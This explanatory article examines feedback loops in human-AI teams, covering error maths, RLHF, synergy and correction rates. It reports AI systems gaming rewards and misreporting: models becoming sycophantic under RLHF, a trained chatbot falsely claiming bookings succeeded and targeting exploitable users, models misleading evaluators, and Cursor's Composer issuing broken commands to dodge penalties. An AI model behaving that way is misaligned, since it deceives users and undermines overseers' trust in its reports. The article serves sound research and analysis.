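# Feedback loops in human-AI collectives: when they improve performance and when they amplify errors

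## What are a human-AI collective and a feedback loop?

A human-AI collective is a group of people and AI systems that produces a joint result and whose members respond to one another's outputs. Examples include a hospital team in which doctors and diagnostic software read the same scans, and a social network whose volunteers correct fact-checks that a language model drafted. Such groups tend to have feedback loops, in which a member's output later becomes part of that member's input, directly or through other members. Some loops reduce the group's mistakes with each cycle, others amplify them, and the same group may contain both kinds.

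### A moderation team

A company might let users report posts they think break its rules. A model reads each report and suggests removing or keeping the post. A reviewer sees the suggestion, reads the post and decides. Every few months, the company retrains the model on the reviewers' decisions, treating them as correct.

Real systems come close to this. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) describes moderators who review videos with a model's help, and whose labels can serve as ground truth for retraining the model. A later version of the tool gave them a button for rejecting a suggestion. Until then, the developers had to infer that an unmarked stretch of video was harmless, when perhaps nobody had watched it. With the button, they could tell when a person had looked and disagreed.

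The reviewers' decisions are embedded feedback, meaning corrections, ratings or decisions from people who work in the system they correct or who live with its effects. The raters behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chatbots to human preferences, are mostly outside the system. Embedded feedback closes a loop through the model only if someone sends it back to the model. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on sorting incoming software problems, observes that existing systems often use human input to check answers after the fact, not as something for the model to learn from. An engineer in such a system can correct an answer, and the model can still repeat the mistake. Control theorists call an arrangement open-loop if it lacks this return path and closed-loop if it has one.

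The members of a collective also have to respond to each other, though the literature doesn't always use the term this way. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) distinguishes the wisdom of crowds, where someone aggregates independent judgements, from collective intelligence, which comes from interaction and mutual feedback. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses "collectives" for something closer to a crowd. The study pooled physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. The physicians and models worked separately, so there was no feedback between them, however accurate the pooled diagnoses may have been.

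### Bias, noise and the direction of a loop

Suppose each reviewer also scores the severity of a post from 0 to 100. The scores run 5 points low on average, and they scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 20. The 5 points are bias, a systematic error in one direction. The scatter is noise. If *n* reviewers score the same post independently and the company takes the average, the expected squared error is

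*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

where *b* is the shared bias and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise. One reviewer gives 25 + 400 = 425. Twenty-five reviewers give 25 + 16 = 41. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, list the shrinking noise term among the basic advantages of groups over individuals, but no number of extra reviewers touches the 25. And the noise term only shrinks at this rate while the reviewers err independently, which is hard to assume once they have all read the same suggestion.

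Whether a model's bias shrinks or grows depends on how people respond to it. Suppose the model keeps flagging posts in which victims quote the abuse they received. If reviewers overturn those suggestions and the company retrains the model on their decisions, the result is a correcting loop, in which the error shrinks with each round. If tired reviewers start approving the suggestions with little scrutiny, the result is an amplifying loop, in which the next training set includes more of these posts as confirmed violations and the retrained model flags even more of them. The loop gain is the factor by which one full pass through the loop multiplies the error.

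Control theory calls a correcting loop negative feedback and an amplifying loop positive feedback. These terms often cause confusion because people also use "negative" for a loop with bad results. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that labels a loop "negative" in which prison cuts people off from credit, which makes them more likely to reoffend. In control theory, that loop is positive.

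### What feedback can change, and how fast

Feedback in the moderation team can change five things: the answer to the current case, how much people rely on the AI, people's own judgement, the weight each member gets in the joint result, and the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts). These change at very different speeds. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, since few studies measure them.

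A reviewer who reads the AI's suggestion can reconsider and change the current answer within seconds or minutes. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), when physicians started with a wrong diagnosis, they corrected it with AI assistance in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the physician. The same physicians sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

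People's reliance on a model changes over a series of cases, and so over hours or days. A reviewer who has seen the model get forty reports right checks the next one less carefully, but one bad miss can make them careful again. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe the general pattern, in which people's behaviour affects the machine's later responses, which in turn alter people's expectations and decisions. *Venire* (2024), which presents a system that helps volunteer moderators on Reddit decide which cases need a panel, raises the concern of an "AI information cascade", in which every moderator follows the model instead of contributing their own judgement. Moderators told the researchers that they made up their minds before looking at the recommendation. This is somewhat reassuring, but people don't always know what influenced them.

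Relying on a model is easy to confuse with a change in judgement. When the model is turned off, a reviewer who had only stopped checking its output will do fine again, because checking is the only option, but one whose idea of harassment has drifted towards the model's will keep making its mistakes. This drift presumably takes weeks or months, as does improving one's judgement by learning from a good model, and most experiments are too short to detect either.

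Zöller and colleagues weighted each language model by its accuracy on a training portion of the cases. The physicians all shared one weight because many of them had diagnosed only one case or a few. The weights can change whenever someone recomputes them, perhaps every week, and new weights can change the collective's answer even if every member gives the same answer as before.

Parameters are usually the slowest to change, but not always. *An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text* (2017) describes a small model that users could retrain by pressing a button, after which the screen showed every changed prediction in bold. It also marked in red any corrections that contradicted one another. New versions of a large deployed model more often come weeks or months apart. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI coevolution* that outsiders don't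 know how often the big platforms retrain their recommender systems.

A reviewer's correction fixes one post immediately, but the model keeps making the same suggestion to every other reviewer until the next retraining. In the meantime, their reliance and judgement adapt to it.

### Five places where a loop can close

Pagan and colleagues offer a more detailed classification. They divide the process of making automated decisions about people, such as those on loans and college places, into parts: the person who applies, their real characteristics, the observable features on record, their eventual outcome, and a model trained on past records that predicts this outcome to inform the decision. They name each loop after the part that the decision alters. The classification covered all the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed.

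| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation: some people are missing from the data |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion | Historical: the data are accurate, but past decisions made the world they describe unfair |
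| Feature | The record of the person | A borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises | Measurement: the record misstates the person |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A high predicted risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier | Measurement |
| Model | The data for the next training round | A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to | Representation |

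Several of these loops can run at once, as they do in the moderation team. Users whose reports keep failing stop reporting (sampling loop). If the company sends reviewers only the posts that the model flags, the posts it misses never get a label (model loop). When a reviewer's decision leans towards the model's suggestion and then goes into the training set, the nearest match is the outcome loop. The fit is rough because an outcome in Pagan and colleagues' scheme is typically a fact about the world, such as a default. In moderation it is another judgement, so nothing outside the loop checks it unless someone arranges for that.

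None of the five loops is inherently harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling version, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. Over 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89. In the feature version, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error shrank to roughly zero as users' clicks fed back into their records. These are toy simulations with hand-picked starting conditions, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are.

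### Synergy, augmentation and the choice of baseline

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways to judge a collective's performance. A collective shows augmentation if it outperforms the humans working alone, and synergy if it outperforms both the humans alone and the AI alone. For example, if the reviewers alone get 70% of reports right, the model alone gets 80%, and the two together get 76%, the collective shows augmentation but not synergy.

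A figure like 76 could arise as follows. Suppose the reviewers and the model err independently on 100 reports. Both are right on 56, only the reviewers on 14, only the model on 24, and neither on 6. The team gets the 56 right. Suppose the reviewers also keep their own right answer in 8 of the 14 cases and accept the model's right answer in 12 of the 24. The team is then right on 56 + 8 + 12 = 76 reports. Compared with the model alone, the reviewers corrected errors on 8 reports and introduced errors on 12.

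Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this way of counting into a general framework. They sort cases into eight patterns by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were each right or wrong. Their definitions imply that a team that always keeps an answer its two members agree on will be more accurate than the AI alone exactly when it corrects more wrong AI answers than it spoils right ones.

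Both results occur in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On classifying bird images, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the pair 90%, a synergy of nine points over people alone. They guess that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

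If the experimenters had reported only the human baseline, both tasks would have looked like successes. Most studies report only that baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. On average, the combinations scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (Hedges' *g*, a difference in means divided by the spread of the scores) and 0.35 lower than the better of the two alone. Those averages cover different sets of experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the 2024 analysis, on mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with combinations 0.64 ahead of people alone and 0.23 behind the better of the two.

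The right baseline depends on what else the company could do. If law or safety rules out full automation, augmentation is what matters. If the company is free to let the model decide, 76% is worse than the result it could have had without any reviewers. A baseline's label can also leave out help that the people or the AI received. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), both the people in the "human-only" condition and the AI in the "AI-only" condition already had the output of a conventional optimisation method to work from. The human-AI team scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of those two conditions, so it showed synergy relative to baselines that already included that method.

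Larger groups complicate the comparison. Existing formal work centres on one person and one AI, according to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Adding an AI to a panel of five also adds a sixth opinion, which reduces noise whether it comes from a person or an AI. Zöller and colleagues therefore held group size fixed, comparing *n* physicians with *n* − 1 physicians plus one language model. Adding either of the two best models improved the group more than adding another physician did. Cui and Yasseri discuss a broader measure, the "c-factor", which predicts how well a group does across many tasks and isn't strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence of its members. The research behind it concerns groups of people, so it may not apply to groups that include AI.

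Synergy is a narrow test. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that two members that perform very poorly alone can pass it by doing slightly better together, that a good average can hide failures on particular subgroups, and that the measure ignores the time and effort the gain required. Researchers can also measure synergy only once they know the right answers, and they understand little about how stable it is when the AI is updated or the people learn.

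That last objection is strongest for a collective with feedback loops, because the baselines also change. Suppose the reviewers rely on the model for a year and their unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, while the team's accuracy stays at 76%. Augmentation rises from 6 points to 16, even though neither the reviewers nor the team became more accurate.

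## How does feedback inside a collective differ from standard training on human feedback?

Standard RLHF doesn't account for how relying on a model can make reviewers less accurate. The people who rate the answers usually don't work with the model afterwards, so the developer only needs their ratings, and any effect the finished model has on judgement is on other people.

### How RLHF works

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step procedure. The developer starts with a language model that can already write fluent text. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a person picks the best one, and the developer collects many such choices.

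Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*. A widely used formula for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), with *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, not on their absolute values. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the collected choices as closely as possible.

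The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/*β*) × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different. A larger *β* means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards whatever scores well.

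### The people in the procedure

The formal version of RLHF in Casper and colleagues' survey assumes a person whose wishes fit one reward function. This person can make random mistakes, but their standards don't change. The survey warns that reality differs from this description in several ways.

The procedure also assumes that outside annotators can stand in for users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that this assumption fails once a model has a very large and varied user base. The annotators can be an unusual group. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 description of its own annotators, about half of whom were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half of whom were between 25 and 34. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) add in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that RLHF often leaves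 out the context of a judgement, such as the person's background and the task they are doing.

Finally, standard training on human feedback targets the output of one model. A rater comparing two explanations of why a post should come down might choose the clearer one. But a reviewer in the moderation team uses the explanation to make a decision, and if the suggestion to remove the post is wrong, a clear and convincing explanation does more harm than a clumsy one.

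| | Standard RLHF | Embedded feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Paid annotators who follow guidelines | People who work in the system or live with its effects |
| What it changes | The model's parameters | The current answer, reliance, people's judgement, members' weights or the parameters |
| Does the giver bear the result? | Rarely | Often, though sometimes only after giving the feedback |
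| Has the AI already influenced the giver? | Mostly through the answers on the screen | Often, through the current suggestion and many earlier ones |
| Where to measure success | On the model's answers | On the joint result |

The table describes typical cases, and both columns have exceptions. Casper and colleagues point out that knowledge workers increasingly delegate some of their work to chatbots, so a paid annotator may have had a lot of help from an AI. A reviewer may never learn what happened to the person whose post they removed.

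People who are affected by the result they give feedback on can notice errors that a rater can't see. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint, which looked the same to them. Anyone who needed the object would have noticed. But noticing an error only improves the feedback if it happens before the feedback is used. A traveller can thank a chatbot for booking a flight and discover at the airport that there is no booking, after the company has already used the thanks for training.

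### Who earned the result?

In RLHF, a rater usually compares two answers from the same model to the same prompt, so the preference must depend at least partly on the answers. But when a team of a model and a human reviewer moderates a post correctly, the result doesn't show whether the model, the reviewer or both deserve the credit. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member or action contributed.

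The team that got 76 of 100 reports right had a model that was right on 80. If the company rewarded the model whenever the team's final decision was correct, it would reward 8 wrong suggestions that the reviewers overruled and penalise 12 right ones that they rejected. The feedback would therefore contradict the quality of the suggestion in 20 of 100 cases. Training would still favour right suggestions, because they lead to a right decision in 68 of 80 cases (85%), compared with 8 of 20 (40%) for wrong ones, but it would need more cases to do so. In a larger group, each member's effect on the result would be even harder to detect.

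More cases don't help fix mistakes that the reviewers always catch. If they overturn every suggestion to remove a post that quotes abuse, the team's decision is the same whether or not the model makes this mistake. Rewards based on that decision therefore don't correct the model, and the reviewers keep doing the extra work of overturning its suggestions. To find out what the suggestions contribute, the company would need comparable posts that reviewers decided on without seeing a suggestion.

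Credit is also hard to assign over time. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on its users' behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but they expect tasks to get longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work. That may be right, but if one verdict covers forty edits, someone still has to find which one caused the problem. Metz and colleagues note that credit assignment is difficult in reinforcement learning in general when rewards are sparse, and that people can help by commenting along the way.

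### Why approval can produce agreement

A more serious problem is that when the people who give the feedback also talk to the model, they may reward it for telling them what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false or show poor judgement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised case, the last training step multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward score and *β* sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model corrects it 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. If agreement scores 1 point higher than correction and *β* is 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68,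 so the trained model agrees 40% of the time. With *β* at 2, it agrees 65% of the time. To produce that 1-point gap, raters only need to prefer the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons.

By the same calculation, training makes agreement rarer if corrections score higher, so RLHF as such doesn't favour sycophancy. With weak optimisation, whether agreement becomes more common depends on the average scores of the two kinds of answer. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect nearly vanishes if the starting model is already confident. In the example with *β* at 1, a model that agrees 1% of the time would end up below 3%. In their experiments, rewards favoured agreement on some of the prompts in standard test sets, and behaviour drifted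 in every configuration they tried.

This mechanism applies to annotators as well as users but, unlike users, annotators usually rate replies to someone else's mistaken beliefs rather than their own.

### Users the model can recognise

The best-known experiment on this problem used models that are now old and small. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They updated the model on these ratings after each round of conversations and used the new version in the next round.

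There were four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users who couldn't see the failure disliked being told about it. The other two involved advice on risky actions and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant learned to claim that bookings had gone through, or to talk users out of travelling.

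Most people don't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from background information about them, and it treated the other 98% appropriately. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

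Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. A chatbot with a long conversation or a stored memory of the user has much more information. This is a disadvantage of embedded feedback, because the context that makes a user's correction informative can also help the model learn what that user will approve of.

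The countermeasures in the experiment worked only partly. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

All the users were simulated, and some behaved in ways that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find and target a small group of exploitable users if they exist and are recognisable, but it can't show how many real users would reward such answers.

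### Outside evaluators can be misled too

Another 2024 experiment used real people, but as outside evaluators with no stake in the answers beyond their pay. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and how an automatic reward scores it. RLHF optimises the automatic reward in the hope that correctness and approval will also improve.

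Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right. They could see the story and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. All evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

After RLHF, evaluators approved of the answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose on the stories from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence, and its faulty programs more often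 passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. They could reward correct answers only by luck, which left plausible arguments as the only thing to reward. The model being trained did see the stories, but they were cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. It ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of cases.

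Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two story setups with complete stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended on more than the shortened stories, and seems fragile. Wen and colleagues had defended the missing information as part of a realistic evaluation, but their paper doesn't mention that information was missing.

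Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the other story setup or the programming experiment. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so that study remains evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when it has no way of being right. But it's weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the model can often earn the reward by being right. Carroll also worked on the experiment with simulated users, and he and his co-authors accept that the general incentive exists. They say it has already caused trouble in deployed products, through training on users' feedback.

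### Approval in deployed products

The most prominent case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version on 28 April.

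The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

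The account is clearer about why the usual checks failed. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was a poor test for sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the model had just been trained to win. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

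Meta reported the kind of numbers that OpenAI left out. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart, or "Love", reaction. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each. A small weight on the Love reward increased Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%.

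The tone became more positive and bubbly, and strong optimisation led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, which is presumably why imitating a goodbye scored so well. The reward model also marked down some justified refusals, since people rarely like being refused. Han and colleagues say the gain of up to 28% came while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is generous to the version that achieved it, because its helpfulness score fell further than the milder version's, and both versions did worse on safety.

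Choosing a better signal has limits. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

Feedback from live users may be safer to train on than a reward model. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that user signals reflect real preferences directly, which leaves the system less room to exploit errors in a learned prediction. In live tests, training on user signals raised watch time by 0.610%, against 0.537% with a reward model, and video views by 0.647%, against 0.505%. In the terms of Wen and colleagues, training on user signals closes the gap between the automatic reward and people's actual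 behaviour, but not the gap between their behaviour and what is good for them, which watch time can't measure.

Cursor's case is more encouraging, perhaps because programmers soon find out whether code works. In March 2026, the company said it was serving a version of Composer to users, turning their responses into rewards, and releasing an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, edits by the trained model survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A surviving edit is better evidence of usefulness than a heart, though these gains are small and concern the company's own product.

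Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when users need real work done, and that each one effectively becomes a bug report. Their argument depends on their condition that the reward captures what users want. In both examples it didn't, and engineers had to correct it. They caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model made edits.

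### A difference of degree

A defender of RLHF could say that most of this contrast is with a simplified version of the method. Casper and colleagues note that in practice developers repeat the three steps or run them all at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning in which a human in the loop sets the objective and keeps refining it, but doesn't have to be present constantly. It counts corrections and implicit signals as feedback, too. On that definition, Meta and Cursor were both doing RLHF with users as the raters. Reinforcement learning from community feedback, a proposal to train AI models to write fact-checks using ratings from X's volunteers, also falls between standard training and feedback inside a collective.

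The reply is largely right. The mathematics doesn't require raters to be uninvolved in the task, and a developer can collect new ratings whenever people's standards change. But repeated training can remove a safeguard. In the example with the false belief, if each round penalises drift only from the previous round's model, with *β* at 1 and the same preference among raters, agreement rises from 20% to 40%, 65% and 83% over three rounds. If the penalty always refers to the original model, agreement stays at 40% after the first round. New ratings can stop the rise if people get tired of the flattery, but may not if people have got used to it. Much the same risk exists without a reward model when a company retrains a model on decisions that the model influenced.

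A developer who uses RLHF can choose to measure the joint result. Wen and colleagues' study shows how much this choice can matter, because each evaluator, together with the model's argument, was in effect a very small collective. With the reward model based on general human preferences, approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 points, but the share of questions that the evaluators got right fell from 59.2% to 51.8%, barely better than guessing between two options. A developer who measured only approval would have recorded an improvement, though the flaws in the training setup probably made the damage larger.

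## How can people's feedback make the collective more accurate?

People's feedback can make a collective more accurate by correcting individual answers, giving more weight to the members who are right most often, and making members better at the task. Each of these can also lower accuracy, and it's easy to calculate when corrections will do so.

### Correcting single answers

Suppose the moderation team's model is right on 80 of 100 reports. The reviewers fix 60% of its errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its right answers. They fix 12 of the 20 errors and spoil 4 of the 80 right answers, so the team gets 88 reports right. The company then switches to a model that is right on 95. If the reviewers' rates stay the same, they fix 3 of the 5 errors and spoil 4.75 right answers. The team now gets 93.25 reports right, which is more than before but fewer than the 95 the model would get alone.

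In general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that people replace with the right answer, and *f* the share of its right answers that they overrule. The team's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* when

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which are 4 to 1 at 80% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%. The reviewers' ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so they improve any model that is correct less than 12/13 (about 92%) of the time and make a more accurate one worse.

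A correcting loop can cross this line as the model improves. If the company retrains the model on good corrections, reviewers who haven't changed can go from helping to harming. Their rates would probably change, though not necessarily for the better. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers *c*. Reviewers who trust the new model more will overrule it less often, whether it is right or wrong, which lowers both rates. The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept spoiling several right answers to catch one missed cancer.

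Reviewers can't easily tell whether their overrulings make the collective more accurate, because each one feels like a correction to them. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work. She recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Experiments suggest that a ratio of 12 is optimistic. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave medical trainees in China an AI that estimated the probability that a lung nodule on a CT scan was malignant. If an estimate of 50% or more counts as a verdict of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of 30 scans, odds of 5 to 1. Trainees who first used it while diagnosing went against 66.7% of its wrong verdicts but also 22.8% of its right ones, a ratio of only 2.9. The formula gives 0.833 × 0.772 + 0.167 × 0.667 = 0.755, which matches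 the trainees' measured accuracy and is lower than the 83.3% the AI scored alone.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, it was right and disagreed with the person's first answer, but people switched to its answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13% of all cases, it disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own right answer in 80% of those cases.

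Out of 100 cases, people gained about 7 right answers by switching to the AI's answer and lost fewer than 3, so the advice helped them. But they corrected only about 10 of the AI's errors while rejecting about 14 of its right answers, so the AI would have been more accurate alone. The result was augmentation without synergy, caused more by people's reluctance to accept good advice than by blind trust in bad advice.

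Telling people to trust the AI more doesn't fully solve this. Berger and colleagues distinguish a person's general willingness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. More willingness lowers both *f* and *c*. This can still make the team more accurate if the AI is much more accurate than the person, but if the person accepts everything, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better than the AI, people need to tell its errors from its right answers.

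### Combining different errors

A collective can have its members answer separately and then combine their answers, instead of asking a person to judge the AI's answer. How much this helps depends on the error correlation *r*, which measures how much members err on the same cases in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors.

When *n* reviewers err independently, averaging their scores divides the variance of the noise, *σ*², by *n*. If every pair of reviewers has an error correlation of *r*, each error also varies together with the *n* − 1 others, and the variance of the average is

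(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A smaller number of independent judges would produce the same noise. This effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five judges count as 2.8 independent ones if the correlation between each pair, *r*, is 0.2, and as 1.2 if it is 0.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand judges count as at most 1.25. This limit also affects groups of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine counted as about 2.2. The formula for the effective number assumes that all members are equally noisy and all pairs equally correlated, and it doesn't account for shared bias.

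The formula also shows why an unusual member can add more than another typical one. Four reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent judges, and a fifth reviewer like them raises this only to 1.67. If the fifth member is instead a model that is just as noisy but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the number rises to 2.27 in a simple average, or to 2.6 if the company gives the model the best possible weight.

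The study of clinical cases by Zöller and colleagues found that physicians and language models made different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list of five in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. Physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models supplied it in 31% to 51% of those. Adding one physician therefore improved every model, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician.

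Each diagnosis on a member's list earned points equal to the member's weight divided by the diagnosis's rank, and the combined list put the diagnosis with the most total points first. Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks a wrong diagnosis first and the right one third, while a physician with a weight of 1 ranks the right one first. The wrong diagnosis gets 1.2 points, and the right one gets 1.4 (0.4 from the model and 1 from the physician). This works well in open-ended diagnosis because there are thousands of possible wrong answers, so errors are spread over many conditions while points for the right answer add up. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so pairing a model with a physician gave more varied errors than pairing it with another model.

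These gains may be larger than they would be in a hospital. The cases were written summaries that editors selected partly for their educational value, and the models date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians would have less to add.

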